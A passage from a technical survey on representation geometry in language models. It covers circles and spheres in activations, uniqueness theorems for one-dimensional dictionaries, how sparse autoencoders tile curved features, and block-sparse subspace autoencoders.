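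The night-sky result comes from *Sky sphere representation in language models*. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. For each object, they fitted a linear map from activations to points on a sphere using all the other objects, then used the map to predict the held-out object's position. At the best layers, the median error was 12 to 21 degrees in six of the seven models.

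Berdnikov and Liokumovich also compared distances between activations with distances on a flat star chart, because a linear map onto a sphere could partly succeed even if the activations formed such a chart. They found no sign of the chart's separate east-west coordinate, which jumps where the chart's edges meet. The sphere appeared strongly only for prompts about nearness in the sky, and it almost vanished from the leading dimensions when prompts asked about an object's age or discovery. Models can also state star coordinates far more accurately than this sphere encodes them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave the sphere's role open, so their results are evidence only of its geometry.

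### Geometry from word statistics

A circle could form even if it isn't needed for any computation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. The paper proves that this symmetry produces the circle of months in word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words occur together.

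A short calculation shows why. Let $g(r)$ be the co-occurrence statistic for months $r$ steps apart, with $g(r) = g(-r)$, and put these values in a $12 \times 12$ matrix whose entry for months $j$ and $l$ is $g(j-l)$. For every whole number $s$,

$$\sum_{l=0}^{11} g(j-l)\cos\frac{2\pi s l}{12} = \left(\sum_{r=0}^{11} g(r)\cos\frac{2\pi s r}{12}\right)\cos\frac{2\pi s j}{12},$$

and the same holds with $\cos(2\pi sl/12)$ and $\cos(2\pi sj/12)$ replaced by sines. The cosine and the sine are therefore eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. An embedding that keeps the pair with $s = 1$ puts the months on a circle, and further pairs add faster loops, like those in the six-dimensional curve above. The equal eigenvalues also leave the axes of each plane undetermined.

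The prediction matched both embedding models and large language models. The circle remained even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects which other words occur. These results make the circles less surprising, but they also make a circle weaker evidence that a model runs an algorithm that uses it.

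*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley, 2025) takes a more general approach. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, the paper's theory relates the geometry of activations to the structure of an underlying space of feature values. Gurnee and colleagues reproduce plots from the paper that show colours, years and dates on curves shaped like the seam of a baseball. Like the word statistics, these plots concern geometry and don't test what the model does with it.

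### The case for one-dimensional atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue that language models build their representations from single directions. They assume that every activation is exactly a linear combination of at most $k$ atoms from a dictionary $A$ of $M$ atoms, with nonnegative coefficients. They also assume that there is a fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that $\|Av\| \geq \gamma\|v\|$ for every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries.

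Suppose a rival dictionary with $M'$ atoms, at most $k'$ of them active, also gives every activation exactly and satisfies the same condition with $k'$ in place of $k$. If the coefficients of $A$ are rich, the rival must equal $A$, up to the order of the atoms, in each of these cases:

- $M' = M$ and $k' = k$.
- $k' < k$, whatever $M'$ is.
- $M' < M$ and $k' < 2k$.

The last two cases never occur, because another dictionary with different numbers can't equal $A$. No dictionary describes the activations with fewer active atoms, and a dictionary with fewer atoms in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

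Richness requires that, for every set $S$ of $k$ atoms, the coefficient vectors in the data that use only atoms from $S$ do not all fit into finitely many proper subspaces of the $k$-dimensional space of such vectors. For example, if $k = 2$ and there are atoms for "tree" and "sidewalk", the data must contain infinitely many different ratios of tree to sidewalk, and the same must hold for every other pair of atoms. No finite data set literally satisfies this condition, so it is an idealisation.

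The proof first shows that the span of any $k$ original atoms lies in the span of some $k'$ rival atoms, so $k' \geq k$. This holds because there are only finitely many rival spans, and the data are too rich for several smaller pieces to cover. If the two dictionaries have the same size and sparsity, their spans match one to one, and intersecting them isolates the atoms, as in the earlier theorems.

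The case $M' < M$ needs a new argument. Peng and colleagues link each original atom to the rival atoms needed to build it. Any set of up to $2k$ original atoms is linearly independent, so building the set takes at least as many rival atoms. If $k' < 2k$, building any $k$ original atoms also takes at most $2k - 1$ rival atoms. They prove from these two facts that every original atom can be paired with a different rival atom, which is impossible when $M' < M$. They also verified their theoretical results in the proof-checking language Lean.

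A second theorem covers autoencoders that are too small to hold all the atoms. If an autoencoder of size $m$ has nearly the lowest possible error, it approximately recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the common features of smaller autoencoders and add rarer features.

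Peng and colleagues tested whether different autoencoders learn the same directions, using two text embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and matched decoder directions one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger autoencoder. Between autoencoders trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

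### Why block data fall outside the theorem

Data made of whole blocks violate richness. With $k$ active blocks of dimension $d$, a signal uses up to $kd$ atoms. If $d \geq 2$ and there are more than $k$ blocks, some set $S$ of $kd$ atoms doesn't consist of $k$ whole blocks, so it contains atoms from at least $k+1$ blocks. Every signal leaves at least one of those blocks inactive, so its coefficients in that block are zero. The coefficient vectors on $S$ therefore lie in finitely many proper subspaces, one for each block that has atoms in $S$.

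The condition fails by a wide margin. With 1,000 planes and two active at once, fewer than one in a million sets of four atoms can satisfy it, because the set must consist of two whole planes. If coefficients can be negative, uniqueness itself must also fail, because rotating the axes within any plane gives a different dictionary of the same size and sparsity. The second theorem also excludes blocks, because it assumes that no two atoms are nearly always active together.

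Requiring nonnegative coefficients causes another conflict. Seven weekdays evenly spaced around the origin sum to zero. If each had a nonnegative coefficient vector, the sum of these vectors would be a nonzero vector that the dictionary sends to zero. The condition on $A$ rules this out if the seven days use at most $2k$ atoms between them. A circle that misses the origin avoids the problem. For example, three perpendicular atoms with coefficients

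$$1+\cos\theta,\quad 1+\cos(\theta-120^\circ),\quad 1+\cos(\theta-240^\circ)$$

trace a circle without any negative numbers.

Peng and colleagues similarly explain curved features as patterns in the activity of several atoms. They recorded the activations of twelve month-related latents from their largest Gemini autoencoder for all 366 dates of a leap year. The principal components of these activations recovered the curved arrangement of the dates without using the latents' directions. Eight colour latents did the same for 374 colours. Because they chose the latents by inspection, this shows that single directions can reproduce a curve, but not that the model treats them as separate features. In the three-atom example, the circle is still irreducible within its plane, and a block model would describe the same activations equally well.

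The theorem therefore establishes only that if activations come from a rich one-dimensional dictionary, that dictionary is the only efficient one. It gives no reason to think that every feature is one-dimensional. Kong and Lucey's theorem also gives the corresponding uniqueness for blocks, for dictionaries of equal size and sparsity.

The 70% figure is harder to interpret. A cosine of 0.7 allows a difference of about 45 degrees. Once a larger autoencoder has four evenly spaced directions in a plane, every direction in that plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, so a plane with arbitrary axes can pass the test. Even a threshold of 0.95 would require only ten directions. But covering all directions in a 16-dimensional block to within a cosine of 0.7 takes more than 1,000 atoms. The result is therefore decent evidence against the view that most learned directions belong to large blocks with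 arbitrary axes, but it provides little evidence about planes.

The tests also used the final vectors of embedding models, while the weekday and character-count results come from activations inside models that generate text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such activations next.

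## Replacing one block with many single directions

Twelve single-direction latents can reproduce the yearly circle of dates, so finding a circle in the activations doesn't rule out a dictionary of single atoms. With enough atoms inside a plane, such a dictionary can replace the plane. Whether the two models really differ depends on how many atoms this takes, how many are active at once, and how heavily the fitting method penalizes their use.

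### How many atoms a circle needs

Suppose a feature can take any value on a circle around the origin, and the reconstruction may miss each point by at most 10% of its length. If only one atom may be active, the best reconstruction is the nearest point on that atom's line, and the relative error is the sine of the angle between the point and the line. An atom therefore covers all points within arcsin 0.1 = 5.74 degrees of its direction. If coefficients can be negative, it also covers the points on the opposite side, for a total of about 23 degrees, so 16 atoms are needed. With nonnegative coefficients, which most sparse autoencoders use, 32 are needed.

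If two atoms can be active at once, two atoms with signed coefficients are enough to reconstruct every point in a plane exactly. If the coefficients must be nonnegative, two atoms reach only the wedge between them, so covering the plane requires three atoms, for example 120 degrees apart.

Tiling means covering one feature with many atoms, each active on only part of it. The seven exact weekdays are especially easy to tile because seven atoms, one for each spoke, reproduce them without error.

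The number of atoms needed grows quickly with dimension. For a feature that covers a sphere in three dimensions, one signed atom covers about 0.5% of the surface at the same 10% limit, so at least 200 atoms are needed. With two active, each pair of atoms spans a plane, and the points close enough to that plane make up 10% of the surface. Five atoms give ten such bands, which always overlap and so can't cover the whole sphere, so at least six atoms are needed. With three active, three atoms are enough.

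### The covering bound

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Let $d$ be the dimension of the feature's subspace, $k$ the number of atoms active at once, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error relative to the feature's length. If $k < d$, the number of atoms $N$ must satisfy

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how much of the sphere the feature covers. For a 16-dimensional feature, reducing the error tenfold multiplies the bound by $10^{15}$ with one active atom, by 1,000 with four and by 10 with eight. Once $k$ reaches 16, a basis of 16 signed atoms gives zero error and the bound no longer applies.

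The proof extends the counting argument for the sphere. Points within a relative distance $\varepsilon$ of a $k$-dimensional subspace make up at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{d-k}$ of the sphere. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ of the $N$ atoms. The points near the subspaces spanned by these choices must cover the feature, so $N^k\varepsilon^{d-k}$ is at least some constant, and taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

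The theorem assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. Seven weekdays don't fill one, and neither does a curve that winds through many dimensions. For the six-dimensional curve from before, whose coordinates are the cosines and sines of $\theta$, $2\theta$ and $3\theta$, 68 nonnegative atoms placed along the curve are enough with one active atom and a 10% error limit. As the error limit $\varepsilon$ shrinks, that number grows only like $1/\varepsilon$, but it would grow at least like $1/\varepsilon^5$ for a feature that filled a patch of the sphere in those six dimensions. The number of atoms needed with one active atom therefore depends mainly on the feature's intrinsic dimension, whereas the size of a block depends on the linear dimension.

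Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several features and noise. Overlap between features then counts as extra error. For example, with 20 active features of equal length and a mutual subspace coherence of 0.01, a 10% error limit has to be treated as 30%. More seriously, the extension requires fewer than $d$ active atoms in total across all features. An autoencoder with 64 active latents satisfies this only for features of more than 64 dimensions, so the extension doesn't apply to weekdays in a typical sparse autoencoder.

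Their synthetic experiment is probably more informative about the usual case. They made each input by adding four of 256 features, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16, and trained TopK autoencoders on these sums. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With 64 active latents, the autoencoder used about $2d$ atoms for a $d$-dimensional feature: 8.1 for four-dimensional features and 31.8 for 16-dimensional ones. One would expect this from a basis in which each axis has one atom for positive values and one for negative values.

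With 32 active latents, the atom count for 16-dimensional features rose to 647, while the count for four-dimensional features stayed at 8.0. But the autoencoder explained only 47% of the variance inside the 16-dimensional subspaces, down from 93%. The larger dictionary share was therefore a sign that the autoencoder had failed to tile these features.

### What the penalty charges

So far we have penalised the number of active atoms in a reconstruction. Many autoencoders instead penalise the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The $\ell_1$ penalty favours tiling even when a basis reconstructs everything.

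Take $m$ signed unit atoms evenly spaced in a plane, so that neighbouring lines are an angle $\alpha = \pi/m$ apart. The cheapest way to write a unit vector uses the two atoms on either side of it. If the vector lies at an angle $\varphi$ from one of them, the two coefficients are $\sin(\alpha-\varphi)/\sin\alpha$ and $\sin\varphi/\sin\alpha$, and their sum is

$$\frac{\cos(\varphi-\alpha/2)}{\cos(\alpha/2)} .$$

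This equals 1 at an atom and $1/\cos(\alpha/2)$ halfway between two atoms. Its average over all directions is $\tan(\alpha/2)/(\alpha/2)$.

| Signed atoms in the plane | Average $\ell_1$ cost of a unit vector | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.273 | 1.414 |
| 4 | 1.055 | 1.082 |
| 8 | 1.013 | 1.020 |
| 16 | 1.003 | 1.005 |
| Every direction | 1 | 1 |

Nonnegative coefficients need twice as many atoms as signed ones to reach the same average ℓ1 norm. With nonnegative coefficients, three atoms are enough for exact reconstruction, but this smallest dictionary also has the highest average ℓ1 norm, 1.654. For seven exact weekdays, seven such atoms bring the norm down to 1.

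### A dense tiling has the same loss as a block

The last row of the table is the block norm, and this holds in any dimension and for any number of blocks. Let the dictionary contain every unit vector in every block. Suppose a code puts coefficients $c_i$ on unit vectors $a_i$, and let $s_\ell$ be the sum of the terms $c_i a_i$ from block $\ell$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|s_\ell\|_2 \leq \sum_{i \text{ in block } \ell}|c_i| ,$$

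with equality if the code uses a single atom that points along $s_\ell$. Since the dictionary contains that atom, the cheapest code for a given set of contributions costs exactly the sum of their lengths. It follows that

$$\min_{c}\ \tfrac12\Bigl\|y-\sum_i c_i a_i\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|c_i| \;=\; \min_{s_\ell \text{ in block } \ell}\ \tfrac12\Bigl\|y-\sum_\ell s_\ell\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\|s_\ell\|_2 .$$

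The right side is the group lasso with orthonormal axes in each block. The two models have the same minimum loss for every signal and every $\lambda$, and they give the same reconstruction.

In optimisation this is a standard fact about atomic norms. Zeng and Figueiredo (2014), in *The Ordered Weighted $\ell_1$ Norm*, define the atomic norm of a vector as the smallest factor by which the convex hull of the atoms must be scaled to contain the vector. If the atoms are the signed unit coordinate vectors, this is the $\ell_1$ norm, and if they are all unit vectors, it is the Euclidean norm. *Soft Recovery With General Atomic Norms* (2017) proves the version for blocks that share no coordinates. *Tight Measurement Bounds for Exact Recovery of Structured Sparse Signals* (2011) shows that groups with shared coordinates give the overlapping group lasso. *Signal Recovery in Unions of Subspaces with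 Applications to Compressive Imaging* (2012) uses the unit spheres of general subspaces as atoms.

Block guarantees therefore also apply to the dense tiling. If $(2k-1)\mu_S < 1$ for $k$ active blocks, minimising the $\ell_1$ norm over all these atoms recovers every block's contribution in a noiseless signal. The ordinary coherence test would give no guarantee, because neighbouring atoms are almost parallel.

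A finite tiling of a plane comes close to this limit. With 16 signed atoms, the penalty on any vector in the plane is at most 0.5% above the block norm. So however much data we have, we can't use reconstruction error plus an $\ell_1$ penalty to distinguish a two-dimensional block from a dense tiling.

In higher dimensions, the number of atoms does distinguish a block from a set of single directions in practice. Four signed atoms keep the penalty within 10% of the block norm for every vector in a plane. A 16-dimensional block would need at least 2.3 million atoms to meet the same bound, since each atom covers only about one part in 2.3 million of the sphere. With just a basis, the penalty for a vector in that block averages 3.24 times its length, so there is a large incentive to add atoms, but no realistic dictionary could include enough to remove it.

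### Why the penalty favours extra atoms

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction inside the feature's subspace lowers the $\ell_1$ loss, even if the dictionary already contains an orthonormal basis. They assume that the feature is spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ and that $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$.

With a basis alone, the best code shrinks every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda$. For points where all coordinates are larger than $\lambda$, this leaves an error of size $\lambda$ along every axis. A new unit atom with coordinates $c$ in the basis, whose signs match those of the point, has an inner product of $\lambda\|c\|_1$ with this error. Unless the new atom is one of the axes, $\|c\|_1$ is greater than 1, so switching it on reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. The loss at such a point falls by at least

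$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\bigl(\|c\|_1-1\bigr)^2 .$$

On a circle of radius 1 with $\lambda = 0.1$, this argument shows that adding an atom at 45 degrees to the axes lowers the average loss by at least about 0.2%. The actual reduction is about 8%, because the coefficients on the axes can also change.

They also show that an autoencoder can reach the better dictionary gradually. If some atoms duplicate basis vectors, turning one duplicate by any small angle towards the middle of the axes lowers the loss, so a basis padded with duplicates is not a local minimum.

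These results concern the best possible code for each point, whereas an autoencoder has to compute its code with a simple encoder. Dalili and Mahdavi also say they don't cover other ways of enforcing sparsity, such as TopK.

The encoder seems to matter a lot. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with an $\ell_1$ penalty on points from a circle of fixed radius. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, levelling off only after dozens. For higher-dimensional spheres, it could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents, as in the TopK experiment. JumpReLU autoencoders, which switch latents off below a threshold, gave the same result.

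The $\ell_1$ penalty can't explain this difference, because it scales with the length of the vector, so an ideal code would reduce it by the same fraction at every radius. A more likely cause is that the encoder selects latents with fixed thresholds. A latent that switches on when its input exceeds 0.98 covers 11 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1. At radius 2 it covers 61 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never switches on. Narrow tiles therefore work at only one radius. Michaud and colleagues consider varying radii more realistic and call this probably the strongest argument against the concern that autoencoders waste latents on tiling.

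### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a curved feature:

- In capture, a fixed group of atoms, no more than the linear dimension of the feature, reconstructs every point on it.
- In tiling by single atoms, which they call shattering, different atoms are active on different regions, with little overlap.
- In dilution, several atoms are active at each point and the active sets overlap, but no small group reconstructs the whole feature.

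Nonnegative latents can't capture a circle around the origin with only two atoms, as this strict sense of capture requires. It seems fairer to allow three or four atoms before calling the result a tiling.

They prove that an idealised decoder captures a feature of dimension $d$ if exactly $d$ dictionary atoms span its subspace and the coherence of the whole dictionary is below $1/(2d-1)$. The decoder picks atoms by orthogonal matching pursuit, so this is essentially the standard guarantee for a known dictionary.

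The assumptions already exclude tiling. For a plane, the coherence must be below 1/3, but among any three atoms in one plane, two have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. The Mistral autoencoder in which Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle also violates this bound, because many of its atoms have neighbours with a cosine above 0.5.

The printed proof also bounds the coefficients on all other atoms by the reconstruction error alone. This bound can't hold for arbitrary codes, because many codes give the same reconstruction when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. Good reconstruction by a trained encoder is therefore not evidence of capture, which has to be tested separately.

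### Synthetic tests of capture

To see when capture happens, Bhalla and colleagues reused the 48 synthetic shapes from their test of the Ising links. The shapes include circles, spheres, helices and flat discs, and each of the two million training points was the sum of four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once.

The capture score tests whether the autoencoder's own codes can reconstruct a shape's contribution using only as many atoms as the shape has linear dimensions. The score was highest with about four active latents. It fell with fewer because unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with many more because redundant atoms became active at each point and diluted the representation.

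The peak comes at four active latents, which is fewer than one might expect. The shapes have 2.6 linear dimensions on average, so four shapes need about 10 signed coordinates, and four latents can't fully capture them all. A high score for small groups of atoms therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder recovered every subspace. Linking latents with the Ising model gave the clearest groups at about 8 to 16 active latents, which better matches the number of coordinates needed.

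### What autoencoders do with language models

Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They then applied the same test to features such as colours, ages, years and weekdays. Reconstruction kept improving until the number of atoms was well above each feature's linear dimension. Some extra atoms are unavoidable with nonnegative latents, but the researchers conclude that the autoencoders were mostly in the dilution regime.

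Individual latents were active on limited ranges of a feature, and several usually covered the same range. For weekdays, different latents responded most strongly in regions around different days.

The pattern was different for years, where some latents responded to the last digit, and so switched on every ten years, while others responded to the decade. These latents don't divide the curve into neighbouring pieces. Last digits and decades also vary nearly independently over a long run of years, so this part of the representation looks more like the sum of two simpler features than one tiled curve.

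Dalili and Mahdavi report a similar spread for months in the Mistral autoencoder. They found 77 latents that responded selectively to month names. At each position on the ring of months, one of only 12 latents made the largest contribution, so the ring is easy to see with a few latents. But these 12 accounted for just 28% of the total activity of the 77.

These autoencoders don't seem to use the very dense tilings that would match a block norm. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder atoms of the GPT-2 and Mistral autoencoders, then divided the number of atoms in each cluster by the number of dimensions that held at least 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral, so a typical cluster has about two atoms per dimension, though some planes may still have many atoms.

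Michaud and colleagues looked for near-duplicate latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma language models. If 32 nonnegative atoms tiled a plane, each would have two neighbours with a cosine of 0.98. In some of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one they examined more closely, which had about 262,000 latents, none of these latents was ever active. A coarse tiling, such as seven atoms for seven days, would not show up in this test because neighbouring atoms would have a cosine of only 0.62. In InceptionV1, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours, but these could be plain duplicates, which an $\ell_1$ penalty doesn't strongly discourage.

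Bhalla and colleagues compared latents across autoencoder designs and found that the decoder directions matched poorly, but the patterns of activity on points from a single feature matched well. A point's position on the feature is therefore more reproducible than the directions that encode it.

### When one feature takes most of the latents

Tiling could also affect which other features an autoencoder finds. Michaud and colleagues model training as a division of $N$ latents among features. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, and its loss with $n_i$ latents is $n_i^{-b}$. If the features lie in perpendicular subspaces and no latent serves two of them, the best division minimises

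$$\sum_i i^{-(1+a)}\,n_i^{-b} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

At the minimum, adding one latent to any feature gives the same benefit, so $n_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)/(1+b)}$. A feature counts as found if its share is at least one latent.

If $b > a$, the benefit of adding latents to common features falls quickly enough that the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $b < a$, most of the new latents keep going to common features, so the number found grows only like $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, for example, using ten times as many latents yields only about five times as many features.

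A single such feature can take up most of an autoencoder's latents. In a simulation, the loss kept falling slowly however many latents tiled the most common feature, while every other feature needed just one latent. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used about 97 million latents on the most common one.

Nobody knows $a$ and $b$ for real activations. Michaud and colleagues measured $b$ at roughly 0.05 on spheres of fixed radius in six to eight dimensions. When the radius varied, the loss soon stopped falling as latents were added, so tiling took few latents.

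To estimate $a$, Michaud and colleagues sorted Gemma Scope latents by how often they are active and found that frequency falls with rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74. They took this to mean that $a$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+a)$, so these slopes would make $a$ negative and put the autoencoders in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies, especially if latents tile features, so the estimate is weak evidence about which regime the autoencoders are in, and the paper leaves that question open.

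### What could tell a block from a tiling

Different forms can have the same loss, but co-activation can show which one an autoencoder has learned. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of the Ising links over all pairs in a group of latents. The average is near +1 for capture and near −1 for a tiling whose atoms exclude each other. Dilution produces mixed signs, so its average falls in between and its groups are harder to find.

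A negative value alone doesn't show that atoms tile one plane, because unrelated features that never occur together also give negative values. The number of dimensions the atoms span helps distinguish the two cases. If 32 atoms tile a plane, they span two dimensions, while 32 unrelated directions would usually span 32. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar check, keeping a group only if its codes concentrate in a few dimensions. Even then, the result describes the autoencoder, because a plane in the network can produce either pattern, depending on the penalty and the number of active latents.

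Another possible criterion is description length, the number of bits needed to state both the dictionary and the codes. Suppose each activation lies in one of 1,000 planes, and compare a dictionary of those planes with one that replaces each plane with 32 single directions, or atoms. Identifying a plane takes about 10 bits, and giving the angle in 32 steps takes another 5. Identifying one of the 32,000 atoms also takes about 15 bits. Both codes must include the activation's magnitude as well, so they are about equally long.

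The dictionaries differ much more in size. In 768 dimensions, describing the planes takes 1.5 million numbers, while describing the 32,000 atoms takes 24.6 million if the model doesn't require them to lie in planes. The block description is therefore shorter overall, but the dictionary is stated only once, so its share of the total shrinks as the data set grows.

The number of bits needed also depends on the form of the data. If a plane contains only seven exact positions, naming one of seven atoms takes 2.8 bits, compared with 5 for a general angle. Dilution is the least efficient of the three forms, because naming the two active atoms out of 32 at each point takes 9 bits and the code also needs a second coefficient.

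Causal interventions can't show whether an activation vector came from a plane or from a tile, because later layers receive only the vector. For example, equal amounts of two atoms evenly spaced on either side of a third add up to a multiple of the third, and the network responds to that vector in the same way whichever atoms produced it.

Moving activations through the plane can show whether the network treats positions in it as a continuum or as separate regions. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B step by step between the averages for neighbouring values of a feature. For temperatures, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly. This is limited evidence for a continuum, because mixing two separate features in changing proportions could also change the output gradually. Sudden changes are more informative. Gupta and colleagues found sudden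 changes between neighbouring weekdays, which fit seven regions better than a continuous circle, even though all seven lie in one plane.

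## Autoencoders whose units are subspaces

An ordinary sparse autoencoder may use many units to cover a plane because each unit has only one direction. In a subspace autoencoder, each unit is a block of several directions that switches on or off as a whole, so a single block can represent the full circle of weekdays. Fel and colleagues, and Dalili and Mahdavi, built versions for activations that are sums of a few blocks. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) instead divides the whole activation space into perpendicular blocks that are always active.

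### From activation to active blocks

Most of the designs for sums of blocks share three steps:

1. **Encode.** A linear map turns the activation $y$ into $d$ numbers $x[\ell]$ for each of the $M$ blocks.
2. **Select.** The $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\|x[\ell]\|_2$ keep their values, and all other blocks become zero.
3. **Decode.** The reconstruction is the sum of $D[\ell]\,x[\ell]$ over the active blocks.

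Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. Coefficients can be negative, because setting negative values to zero would confine a two-atom block to the wedge between its atoms.

Fel and colleagues call their versions block-sparse featurizers and describe three of them:

- In the free form, the encoder and decoder are separate matrices.
- In the orthonormal form, which they call Grassmannian, the atoms of each block are perpendicular unit vectors, and the encoder is $\gamma D^\top$ with one learned number $\gamma$ for all blocks. Training makes the atoms perpendicular again every 20 steps.
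- The group-lasso form replaces the selection step with shrinkage. It multiplies $x[\ell]$ by $1 - \theta_\ell/\|x[\ell]\|_2$, or by zero if this is negative, where $\theta_\ell$ is a learned threshold. The loss also includes the sum of block norms whenever too many blocks are active.

Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) is close to the free form but adds a penalty on the rank of each block.

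Selecting blocks in one step is cheaper than block orthogonal matching pursuit but needs stronger conditions. Suppose the blocks have orthonormal atoms and the lengths of the active contributions lie between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$. In the orthonormal form, an active block's projection has length at least $s_{\min} - (k-1)\mu_S s_{\max}$, and an inactive block's has length at most $k\mu_S s_{\max}$. The selection is therefore correct if

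$$(2k-1)\,\mu_S < \frac{s_{\min}}{s_{\max}} .$$

When all contributions are equally long, this is the usual coherence condition. If one feature's contribution is ten times as long as another's, the permitted overlap is a tenth as large.

The coefficients can be wrong even when the selection is correct. For the Monday-and-April signal $(1, 0.71, 0, 0.71)$, the orthonormal encoder gives the weekday plane coordinates proportional to $(1, 0.71)$, whereas Monday's are $(1, 0)$. The nonzero second coordinate comes from April. A free encoder can subtract the last two entries of the signal from the first two and recover Monday exactly. But if the dictionary also contains the colour plane, no linear encoder can separate all three planes, because they have six coordinates in total and the signal has only four.

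### A Bayesian reason to count active blocks

Fel and colleagues derive the penalty from a probability model. Each block is active with probability $p$, and an active block's coordinates are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac12\|y-Dx\|_2^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\,V\right).$$

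The first term comes from the noise. An inactive block contributes $\log(1-p)$ to the logarithm of the prior, and an active one contributes $\log p - \log V$ wherever it lies in the ball. The penalty from the prior therefore depends only on the number of active blocks. If the density instead falls exponentially with the block's norm, the same argument gives the group-lasso penalty.

The value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of length, which is a flaw. For one plane with $p = 0.02$, $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula switches the block on when the signal's projection is longer than 0.32. If we measure every length in units a tenth as large, the threshold becomes 0.44 in the original units. This happens because the formula compares the probability of being exactly zero with a probability density. If we instead compare the total probabilities that the block is active and inactive, $V$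 is replaced by $V/(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}$, and the threshold is equivalent to about 0.40 whatever units we use. The flaw doesn't undermine the case for counting blocks, and in practice the free and orthonormal forms fix $k$ directly.

### Recovery of known features

Fel and colleagues tested their designs on synthetic data with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were lines and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, each in a randomly oriented subspace of up to three dimensions. Each of the 300,000 training points was a noiseless sum of four features. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence, then measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block reconstructed on its own.

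| Method | Average share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces (oracle) | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |

For a feature with d linear dimensions, they used the TopK autoencoder's d best-fitting atoms, so the autoencoder wasn't limited to one atom per feature.

SMixAE and MFA are two other designs with multidimensional units. SMixAE passes activations through a rectifier, which mostly suppresses negative values, and selects units across a batch. Allowing signed codes and selecting $k$ blocks for each activation raised its score to 0.85. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, assumes that every activation comes from a single component, so it can learn the right subspaces but fail to reconstruct a sum of them. Adding contributions from several subspaces raised MFA's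 score to 0.88, but this drops the single-component assumption.

The test suited block models because features occurred together at random, so no two planes were always active together. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings, which for the free form included $k = 4$, the true number of active features. Still, the result goes beyond what the coherence theorem guarantees. With $k = 4$, the theorem requires $\mu_S < 1/7$, and 128 random subspaces in 128 dimensions almost certainly include a pair too close to meet this bound.

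In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic experiment with features of one to 16 dimensions, blocks did clearly better on large features. With a budget of 32 active coefficients, SASA explained 83% of the variance inside the 16-dimensional subspaces, against 47% for the TopK autoencoder. It used about two blocks of width eight for each of these features, the fewest possible. For one-dimensional features, TopK did better, explaining 99.6% of the variance against 92% for SASA. One likely reason is that only four blocks could be active, so when a large feature took up two of them, too few remained for the other three features.

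### What the blocks contain in vision models

The true features of the vision model DINOv3 are unknown, so Fel and colleagues used a physical variable they could control, the position of the sun. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving the sun and searched for blocks whose contributions varied with the lighting across all twelve. One block's norm followed the measured brightness at every height of the sun, and another followed the amount of shadow. This is stronger evidence than a set of example images because the lighting is known, but it covers only two selected blocks.

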